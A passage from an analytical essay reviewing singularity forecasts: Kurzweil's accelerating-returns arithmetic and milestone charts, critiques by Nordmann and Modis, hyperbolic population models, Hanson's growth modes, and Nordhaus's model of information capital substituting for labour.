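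Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives Kurzweil's larger numbers. The first decade then counts as 20 years (10 × 2), the second as 40 (10 × 4), and the next five years as 40 (5 × 8), for a total of 100.

| Period | Smooth doubling | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 14 years | 20 years | 25 (2001), 20 (2005) |
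| First 25 years after 2000 | 67 years | 100 years | 100 |
| Twenty-first century | about 14,800 years | about 20,500 years | about 20,000 |

The overstatement does not affect his main comparison. By either method, progress in the twenty-first century is roughly a thousand times that of the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

In 2005 he added that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, assumes that the intervals would keep halving, and objects that nobody could sustain this. If they did keep halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in about 2028. But under Kurzweil's rule the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals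 keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so the rule doesn't imply a date when progress becomes infinite.

### Measuring the rate of progress

All of these numbers depend on the rate of progress doubling every decade, and that claim requires a measure of progress. Kurzweil uses the time between major milestones. His chart runs from the origin of life through the first mammals, stone tools, agriculture and printing to the personal computer and the World Wide Web. When he plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic axes, the points fall roughly on a straight line.

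That line does not support a doubling every decade. At one end, life appeared about four billion years ago and cells followed two billion years later. At the other, the personal computer appeared about 28 years before Kurzweil's book and the web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the next milestone came about halfway to the present. On a line through those points, the wait for the next milestone halves over a decade only between twenty and ten years ago, whereas between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago it took a millennium to halve.

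Kurzweil's own examples also suggest a slower acceleration than one halving per decade. He writes that a major shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes only a few years now. That time has therefore halved five or six times in a thousand years, whereas halving every decade would make a hundred. He could answer that the acceleration has itself accelerated and that a decade is only the current figure, but the figure would then rest on the last few milestones, which are the hardest to judge.

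If each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and the present, the milestones also pile up at the date the chart is drawn. History may really have been about to reach a climax in 2005, or people may divide recent history more finely than the distant past. A historian in 1900 with the same habit would have drawn a similar line ending in 1900. Sandberg warns that such lists of milestones suffer from this bias, since people have more information about recent events and find them more dramatic.

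Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plots fifteen lists of key events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same trend. Most of this work came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected thirteen lists to avoid relying on his own selection and grouped their events into 28 "canonical milestones".

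By contrast, according to Sandberg, Modis found that the growth of complexity in the data best fitted one enormous S-curve, with the present about halfway up, so change would be about to slow down. After Kurzweil replotted the data, Modis published a sharp response in 2006 that questioned the independence of the lists, Kurzweil's method, and the assumption that technology is accelerating.

The point about independence is strong. Combining many lists cancels out random disagreements about dates but not a bias that all the compilers share, and all of them were looking back from about the same time. Two of the fifteen lists are also Modis's own. But Modis's S-curve relies on the same milestones, so it is no safer as a forecast. When an S-curve has reached a tenth of its final height, it is only 10 percent below the matching exponential, and data this rough could not reveal such a gap.

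### The knee of the curve

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. In 2024 he said the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s.

An exponential curve has no particular point where it bends upwards. Suppose something doubles every decade. On a chart from 1900 to 2000, the line looks flat until around 1970, when it reaches an eighth of its final height and seems to bend upwards. If the chart runs to 2050, the bend appears around 2020, and 1970 looks flat. The bend always appears shortly before the end of the chart, so it can move from 2005 to the 2020s without any change in the trend.

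Kurzweil's idea makes more sense when something outside the curve sets a scale. He tells a story about lily pads that double in number every few days. Seven doublings before they cover a lake, they occupy less than 1 percent of it, and the owner goes on holiday without worrying. Because the lake has a fixed size, there is a moment when the owner should have noticed. In computing, the capacity of the human brain would play the role of the lake. The important date would then be when machines pass that capacity, regardless of the curve's shape.

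### Nordmann's objections

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denies that technological progress has sped up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics before she died in the 1960s. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and reproductive medicine as the major advances of his own lifetime.

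Like any list of milestones, this one is selective, but it measures how much technology changes people's lives, which Kurzweil's computing data do not. Computers could improve as fast as Kurzweil claims while daily life changed no faster than it did for Nordmann's grandmother. By Kurzweil's own rule for networks, the value to each user rises with the logarithm of the network's size, so if the network grows exponentially, each user's benefit rises by the same amount every year.

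Nordmann also objects to extending Moore's law to other fields. A device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood does not let doctors predict disease unless pathology and physiology also advance, and doctors already have more data than they can use.

Kurzweil's best counterexample is the human genome. He recalls that in 1990 biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century. If output doubled every year, the work would finish in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. By 2024 the cost of sequencing a person's genome had fallen by about 99.997 percent.

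Medicine has moved much more slowly than sequencing. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that they would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug arrived in that time, and the successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s work largely by reducing appetite. Exponential forecasts have done well on the falling cost of processing information, but worse on advances that required learning how a living body would respond.

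### 2029, 2045 and the merger

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it will be unable to tell it from a person. He has also consistently predicted that the Singularity will come in about 2045.

Kurzweil used an estimate of the brain's computing power to reach the first date. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his fitted curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. Large errors in the estimate make little difference to the date. In 2005 he acknowledged that simulating every neuron in full detail might require 10^19 calculations per second, which adds only about eight years on the same curve.

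Hardware alone would not be enough, and Kurzweil has changed his account of where the software comes from. His 2005 book proposed scanning the brain, working out the methods it uses and copying them. He expected a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within twenty years, but neuroscience is still far from that. In 2024 he instead credited artificial neural networks with many layers, which learn from large amounts of data. Researchers had known the basic idea since the 1960s, but the networks became practical only after computing power per dollar had risen billions of times. Kurzweil was therefore right that cheap computing would make a way of developing the software possible, although he was wrong about which one.

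Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 has gained a lot of support. He cites a 2018 survey in which experts expected it around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date, and it later moved as early as 2026. He also points out that by the time a machine passes the Turing test, it will have abilities far beyond those of people in most fields. It will have to hide them to pass, because solving any mathematical problem instantly, for example, would reveal that it wasn't human.

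The second date, 2045, is less firmly grounded. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend more than $100 billion a year on computing. That spending would add 10^25 calculations per second each year, a tenth of his figure for all human brains together. By mid-century, he calculates, machine intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence. His projected curve has no distinctive feature at 2045, and AI Impacts concludes that the date comes largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computing would disrupt society.

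In 2005 Kurzweil imagined the merger happening through billions of robots the size of blood cells, which would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. In 2024 he predicted that during the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud. He expected the biological part of the mind to stay the same size while the artificial part grew exponentially. If the artificial part began at a thousandth the size of the biological part and doubled every year, it would equal the biological part after about ten years and be about a thousand times larger after twenty.

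Connections between brains and computers may not improve as fast as computers do. Nordmann describes early experiments in which people sent signals from their brains to a machine. They managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the rate would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the rate was limited by the intense concentration each bit required. Removing that limit, he argued, would take far better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain, and faster chips do not provide that knowledge.

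Kurzweil also does not share Vinge's fear that the singularity would end the human era. He insists that civilisation will remain human even when almost all its intelligence is artificial, because that intelligence will have grown out of people. He defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations. By that definition, almost any successor people created could count as human, including the ones Vinge feared.

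## Hanson: a jump to a faster rate of economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, took "singularity" to mean "a period of extremely rapid growth" and asked what an economy would need to grow that fast. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil defined the singularity by the size of the economy. By 1998, other researchers had been fitting accelerating curves to world population for almost forty years. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output over most of history because, until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so a larger economy mainly meant more people.

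### A population curve that reaches infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three electrical engineers supposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, might do better as their numbers rose. They let the growth rate depend on population, estimated how strongly, and obtained

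N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent. Since the exponent is almost 1, this is nearly the p = 2 curve from the first section, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. They picked Friday 13 November, presumably as a joke, and called the event a singularity in the mathematical sense. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

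In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derived the same pattern from two economic assumptions. The first is that inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it, so a population twice as large, with twice as many potential inventors, should improve technology twice as fast. The second is that better technology supports more people, whose numbers rise until income per person falls back to subsistence.

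Let L be population, A the level of technology and Y output. With a fixed amount of land, Y = AL^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is AL^(α−1). If it always returns to a subsistence level s, then

L^(1−α) = A/s.

So the growth rate of population is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology. If each person contributes g to that rate, technology grows at the rate gL, and

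dL/dt = [g/(1 − α)] L².

Kremer checked this against 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and was close to zero when extrapolated to a population of zero, as the equation requires. With that coefficient and the 1960 population of 3.02 billion as a starting point, the equation gives an infinite population in 2023.

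He also found support that doesn't depend on the timing of ancient growth. Among societies that had no contact with one another before 1500, those that started with more land, and therefore more people, advanced faster. The economists Ashraf and Galor tested the subsistence assumption for the years 1 to 1500. They found that more productive land and better technology made populations denser but had no significant effect on living standards.

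### What happened after 1970

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Population was still above the 1960 formula's prediction in 1994, according to the mathematician Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*. But for 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

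Kremer could already explain the slowdown. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so if technology improves quickly enough, income rises above subsistence. Above some level of income, people have fewer children, so the p = 2 stage ends because people are richer, not because they run out of food. In 1993 he had only two observations after the apparent break, and his statistical tests for it gave mixed results.

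Later data have settled that point. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) states the change in its title, and *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) fits the years from 1970 to 2023 with a curve that never becomes infinite. A long extrapolation can still be implausible without reaching infinity. The curve's equation gives 73.9 billion people in 2260, which the paper calls unsustainable.

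Slower population growth does not necessarily slow the economy as much. Sandberg reports that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested parents now invest more in fewer children, each of whom contributes more to technology. Economic output is therefore a better measure than population for the last century or two.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the world economy has grown at a few steady rates, each more than a hundred times faster than the last, rather than along one accelerating curve. He took estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong (1998) and replaced the earliest figures with population estimates from genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

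He then looked for the combination of exponentials that came closest to the logarithm of output, so that a 10 percent miss counted equally in 5000 BC and in 1950. A simple sum needed four terms. One of them, which doubled every 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth out the industrial revolution. So he combined the old sector of the economy, x, with the new one, y, using

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

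When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch to the faster sector more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry it was 0.094, which makes sense if industry and farming helped each other. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The best single curve with a finite-time singularity had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

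| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times |

Hanson included brain growth only as a rough comparison, since brains are not economic output. To estimate the next mode, he assumed that growth would speed up by the same factor as in one of the earlier jumps. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,301 days) would fall to about nine days if divided by 246, the factor for the jump to farming, or to sixteen days if divided by 144, the factor for the jump to industry. Even at the slower rate, the economy would become about seven million times larger in a year.

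Hanson was less sure of the date of the jump. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996, before he revised the paper in 2000. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, it will end in 2072.

In 2008 Hanson presented the argument to engineers in the IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. He called each of these transitions a singularity, meaning "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", and judged how abrupt each was by comparing it with the previous economy's doubling time. Farming took over within a few millennia, while the hunting economy had taken about a quarter of a million years to double. Industry took over within a few centuries, while the farming economy had taken 900 years to double. In both cases, a forecast based on the old trend would have been badly wrong before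 the economy was due to double again. By Hanson's definition, two singularities have already happened, and neither involved superhuman minds or infinite growth.

The essay puts the next doubling time at a week to a month, but its own figures imply three weeks to three months, since it has the economy doubling every 15 years and past jumps speeding up growth 60 to 250 times. The shorter range roughly fits the 6.3-year doubling time, but the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson also thought the published opening was too bold. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that his last draft had said only that such a break might come, but the magazine printed that he expected one.

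### What could cause another jump

In his first 1998 essay, Hanson doubted that any single technology could quickly cause such a jump. Growth depends on how much people invest and on the return from the worst project they are willing to fund. He estimated that in 1995 people devoted 34 percent of capital to making more capital, the worst funded project returned 10 percent a year, counting benefits to outsiders, and consumption per person grew by 2 percent. In his equations, growth rises sharply as the invested share approaches 50 percent. At 49 percent, consumption grows by 77 percent a year, but the worst funded project must return 160 percent.

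A technology that improves only the best projects cannot bring very fast growth. Hanson argued that even nearly free electricity would change little in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. He expected all new technologies combined to bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. In the same month, he announced his work on growth modes in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) and wrote that a jump might come within 50 years. The longer forecast requires a cause broad enough to raise returns everywhere, while the shorter one assumes only that the historical pattern repeats.

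Replacing human labour might have a broad enough effect to speed up growth across the economy. Hanson pointed out that in rich countries about two thirds of income goes directly to wages, while manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of American GDP. He thought the most likely way to replace workers was to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. People could then copy a trained worker as easily as software.

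Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out the consequences in a model that does not depend on growth modes:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U.

In Hanson's model, output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labour consists of human workers and machines that can do the same jobs. At first such machines cost too much, so firms use none. Ordinary computers complement human workers at this stage by making them more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, firms build machine workers too. Nobody will pay a person more than the cost of an equivalent machine, so wages start to fall along with computer prices.

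When growth is steady, its rate is

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He let technology improve by 1 percent a year and population grow by 1.5 percent, and had computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Before machine workers, growth is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year.

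Afterwards machines supply essentially all the labour, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 = 45 percent a year.

The numerator is five times larger because the economy's main input now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator halves because the economy can now use its output to make workers, which strengthens the feedback. Together, these changes make growth about ten times faster, so output doubles every 18 months.

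The model also reconciles the view that automation raises wages with the view that it lowers them. Wages can rise for generations while machines do a few jobs, then collapse when machines do most jobs. In a version with many kinds of job, machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to doing 75 percent in four years. People who own capital could still grow rich as their wages vanish. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that α falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and wages keep rising with the economy.

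The model gives a reason to expect a jump in growth, but its doubling time of 18 months is roughly sixty times as long as nine days. Hanson calls his estimate conservative because technology in the model improves no faster when the economy grows faster. When he let technology and computers improve with experience, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.24 made growth accelerate continually instead of holding steady. But he also assumes, less conservatively, that firms can build machine workers instantly and that computer prices keep falling at the same pace however many computers the economy needs.

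### How much the ancient record can support

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) describes most figures for early populations as "educated guess-work". For prehistory, researchers often multiply the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so growth in these estimates may show only that people were moving into new continents, not that they were inventing anything. Hanson avoided some of these estimates, but his hunting mode rests on very few population figures: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and four million in 10,000 BC.

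The output figures also rest on assumptions. DeLong inferred early income per person from population growth. For the period since 1800, he multiplied output per person by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for goods that had not existed before. That adjustment accounts for two of the about nine doublings that Hanson attributes to industry.

Kremer has a good answer to part of this. Random errors should hide his pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast, while his pattern links smaller populations with slower growth. Population also grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by about 2 percent in the 1960s, and no plausible error could account for an acceleration that large. But the same data are much too rough to show whether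 growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

Roodman tried to test this by modelling growth as a single accelerating process with random shocks. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC, predicting each figure from only the earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. That favours Hanson's view that industrialisation broke with the earlier growth pattern. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, which Roodman treats as a paradox, not a forecast.

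Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's model predicted. In his fit, two growth modes reached equal size in 2020, when the economy should have grown at the average of their rates, about 5.5 percent a year. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. Spreading DeLong's fourfold adjustment evenly over two centuries would add only about 0.7 percentage points to that rate. Hanson's machine-intelligence paper also cited a median projection, from an early version of the growth-mode work, that output would be doubling every one to two years from around 2025, but output is not growing that fast.

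The narrow range of nine to sixteen days comes largely from the choice of formula. The simple sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, and gives a next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. It also did better when Hanson used only data up to 1900, predicting that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days. Two or three transitions show how large such jumps have been but provide very little evidence about whether another will happen.

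In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. This is evidence against Kremer's p = 2, but not against every curve with a finite-time singularity, since any p above 1 produces one. Hanson's alternative also allows explosive growth. If each mode were a hundred times faster than the last and ended after a similar number of doublings, the later modes would last days and then minutes, and their total length would be finite. Hanson doesn't predict this, because he expects growth to reach physical limits first.

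More than one mechanism could also produce the accelerating curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives it from innovation that combines existing things into new ones, so that each addition creates more possible combinations. A good fit to the curve therefore does not confirm Kremer's account of what drives it.

In the newest re-examination, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) tests the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He uses output since 10,000 BC or earlier to estimate how much growth rates tend to change over long periods, then checks the expectation against that estimate. This method does not require him to name a date or choose a cause. But the early figures are reconstructions, and if Hanson is right about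 the shape of history, the record contains only two large accelerations from which to estimate the odds of a third.

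## Nordhaus: an economy that runs on information capital

Nordhaus started from a possible cause, the falling price of computing, rather than from a pattern in the historical record. He worked out when falling prices would accelerate a whole economy. He circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* as a working paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in an economics journal in 2021. In the first version, he said he was writing neither for nor against the singularity. Economists concerned with long-run growth usually worry that it will slow down, and he wanted to use the same tools to examine whether it might speed up.

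### From computing power to economic growth

Nordhaus took his account of the technology from computer scientists, chiefly Moravec and Kurzweil. In the published article, he reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. He probably means that a dollar bought 53 percent more computing each year, since he also treats a 100-million-fold speed-up as about four decades of progress. That speed-up would take 43 years if computing per dollar grew by 53 percent a year, but only 24 if the cost fell by 53 percent a year.

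He also adopted Good's concept of the ultraintelligent machine and the idea that such machines could make people economically superfluous. But he did not accept that fast growth follows from fast computers. An industry contributes to national growth in proportion to its economic value, so one that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year adds just 0.2 percentage points. As Nordhaus puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food, which phones cannot produce, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

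In Nordhaus's economic singularity, growth speeds up across the whole economy as improvements in computing and AI spread from one sector to the next. As a working threshold, he used growth of 20 percent a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years.

His main result is that fast-improving computing raises overall growth only if people can readily substitute information for other things. The elasticity of substitution must be above one, either between the goods that consumers buy or between the inputs that firms use. If it is below one in both cases, better computers eventually stop affecting growth. In 2015 Nordhaus thought that either kind of substitution could bring about a singularity. By 2017 he had concluded that substitution between consumer goods could raise growth only to a ceiling, and that only substitution in production could raise it without limit.

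### The demand side: Baumol's disease in reverse

The argument about consumers comes from the economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Beethoven's time, while factory workers produce far more than they used to. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people go on buying them anyway, a growing share of spending goes to industries whose productivity barely rises, and overall growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus pointed out that spending can instead move towards the industries that improve fastest, which he called "cost euphoria".

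In his model, people buy two goods, information and handicrafts. Producers make both from the same input, but productivity grows at a fast rate h₁ in information and a slow rate h₂ in handicrafts. Competition passes the gains on to buyers, so the price of information falls relative to handicrafts at the rate h₁ − h₂. With an elasticity of substitution σ, the relative quantity that people buy rises at σ(h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity, so spending on information relative to handicrafts changes at the rate

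(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

As information becomes more plentiful, consumers spend a growing share of their budget on it if σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods, is above one, and a shrinking share if σ is below one. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives a historical example of each case. Factory goods easily replace handmade ones, and people spent more of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful. Food is hard to replace, and people spent less of their income on it as it became plentiful.

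Nordhaus applied the formula to computers, which made up about 2.0 percent of American consumer spending in 2000. Over the next decade their price fell by about 10 percent a year relative to other goods. If the elasticity is 1.25, relative spending on computers rises by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percent a year, and their share reaches about 2.6 percent after ten years. He says this is almost exactly what happened. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share would have fallen to 1.2 percent.

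The effect on total growth is small. In Nordhaus's figures, consumption growth rises from 1.20 to 1.26 percent a year over the decade, which is consistent with annual productivity growth of 1 percent in other goods and 11 percent in computing. Computing would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending, and total growth would then be 6 percent. Total growth can never exceed 11 percent because it is an average of growth in the two industries. Computing may also be an unusually favorable example. Nordhaus found that, among American consumer goods since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending.

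### Simon's two predictions

For production, Nordhaus went back to Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and leading economist. In 1965 Simon wrote that computers would, "in our time", be able to do anything a person can. Yet he expected automation to raise productivity without greatly speeding up its growth.

Simon's reasoning used one equation. If a unit of output sells for 1 and takes a_L units of labour and a_K units of capital, then under competition its cost must also equal 1:

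w·a_L + (1 + r)·a_K = 1,

where w is the wage and r the interest rate. An invention that reduces either input makes the unit cheaper to produce at the old wage and interest rate. Firms then compete for workers and capital until the cost is back at 1, so wages, interest or both must go up. Suppose labour accounts for 0.65 of the cost and a new machine halves the labour needed. If interest does not change, wages double.

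Simon thought savers would supply as much capital as industry wanted at a nearly constant interest rate, and that capital's share of income would stay about the same. Almost all the gains would therefore go to workers. Nordhaus accepts the equation but calls the constant share a mistake, because it excludes the case in which capital replaces labour and takes a growing share of income. He thinks if Simon was right about what computers could do, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal.

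### The supply side, from production function to growth rate

The model has one product, which people can either consume or turn into new capital. Two equations describe it:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here Y is output, K is information capital, A is the productivity of that capital, and L is labour. Nordhaus counts every input other than information capital as part of L. The economy saves a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year. All technical progress raises A, so better computers have the same effect as more computers.

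Suppose that 1 percent more effective capital, AK, raises output by α percent. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so 1 percent more labour must raise it by 1 − α percent. Writing g( ) for a growth rate and n for the growth of labour,

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)n.

Under competition, α is also capital's share of national income. The second equation gives g(K) = sY/K − δ, and so

g(Y) = α[g(A) + sY/K − δ] + (1 − α)n.

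If the elasticity is exactly one, α is constant. In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate, and the equation reduces to g(Y) = n + αg(A)/(1 − α). With a capital share of one third, a constant workforce and capital productivity that improves by 10 percent a year, output grows by 5 percent a year. This is fast by present standards, but the rate does not increase.

An elasticity above one makes α rise. Effective capital is growing faster than labour, firms keep replacing the scarce input with the plentiful one, and capital's share tends to one. The labour term then disappears from the equation. If A grows at a constant rate h, growth tends to

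g(Y) = h + s(Y/K) − δ.

Output is by now proportional to AK, so Y/K is proportional to A and also grows at the rate h. The growth rate of output therefore includes a term, s(Y/K), that grows exponentially. If h is 10 percent, s(Y/K) has reached 10 percent and there is no depreciation, output grows 20 percent a year. Since s(Y/K) doubles about every seven years, growth reaches 30 percent after seven years, 50 percent after fourteen, 90 percent after twenty-one and 170 percent after twenty-eight.

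Such acceleration is possible on the supply side because the economy produces its own information capital. Each machine can help make more machines, and as A rises, each one makes more of them per year. This cannot happen on the demand side, where the input grows regardless of what producers make with it.

### The simulation, and why wages soar

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor a possibility only for "distant millennia". He kept labour constant, raised the productivity of capital by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. Wage growth reaches 200 percent in year 80, so wages triple within a year. Slower improvement in capital greatly delays this,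 but the pattern stays the same as long as effective capital grows faster than labour.

Wages soar even though labour's share of income tends to zero. To see how, take the standard production function with an elasticity of 1.25, and let capital's share start at 35 percent:

Y = [0.35(AK)^0.2 + 0.65L^0.2]^5.

If AK, L and Y all start at 1 and L stays there, the wage is 0.65Y^0.8 and labour's share of income is 0.65/Y^0.2. The wage here is what one more unit of labour would add to output. As output rises, the wage rises and labour's share falls.

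| Output, as a multiple of the start | Wages, as a multiple of the start | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 4% |

Wages rise because workers and machines are not perfect substitutes. A person still adds something that another machine would not, and this becomes more valuable as machines become more common. But firms can replace workers with machines easily enough that wages grow only 80 percent as fast as output. Nordhaus describes labour as getting crumbs from increasingly huge mountains of cake, because its share of output shrinks even as wages rise.

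Under the same function, capital's share does not reach 80 percent until output is about 363 times its starting level and wages are 112 times theirs. These changes would come before the economic singularity, so people in this model would have plenty of warning, as Nordhaus expects.

### Which workers, and which machines

The wage result holds well beyond his simulation. In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that, in models of this type, more or better capital never lowers the wage, and raises it unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. But these models have only one kind of worker and one kind of capital, and the result can fail when there are more.

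Nordhaus considers two kinds of worker. If computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, unskilled wages fall in step with the price of computers. If that price fell 10 percent a year, unskilled wages would halve about every seven years, while skilled wages would soar, as in the simulation. He compares the unskilled with the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people such as John D. Rockefeller who could add several columns of figures at once. They were in great demand until adding machines made the skill worthless. Computers could instead replace doctors and professors, while people are still needed to plug in the machines. The professionals would then move into unskilled work, and wages would end up more equal than in the first case.

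Trammell and Korinek describe another way for wages to fall. In their account, owners of capital can build robots that work alone or equipment for people to work with. When robots improve, owners move capital from equipment to robots, and workers have less to work with. Wages then rise only if the technology that workers use improves fast enough to make up for the loss. If equipment earns a third of the income in the workers' sector, that technology has to improve at least half as fast as the robots. Nordhaus rules this out by assuming that all capital helps workers.

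Nordhaus expects the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", meaning that all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. John Maynard Keynes had foreseen the opposite, the "euthanasia of the rentier", in which capital becomes so plentiful that owning it earns nothing. Nordhaus adds that people own corporations, directly or through their governments, so the income would still reach people. Who would get it depends on politics, taxes and inheritance.

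His equations imply that the return on capital and real interest rates would rise, although he writes that they would fall to zero. Before depreciation, a unit of capital earns αY/K, which rises without limit as α tends to one and Y/K keeps growing. In Trammell and Korinek's account, the interest rate likewise rises with A. People who began with savings would therefore earn ever higher returns, while people who lived on wages would fall behind them even though their pay would also rise rapidly.

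### What changes below one

If the elasticity is below one, capital's share tends to zero even though effective capital keeps growing. The growth equation then reduces to g(Y) = n, so output grows only as fast as the workforce and output per person stops growing.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares, the production function becomes

Y = 1/(0.35/AK + 0.65/L).

However large AK gets, output cannot rise above 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times its starting level. The table shows how output would change with different amounts of effective information capital if labour stayed constant.

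| Effective information capital | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
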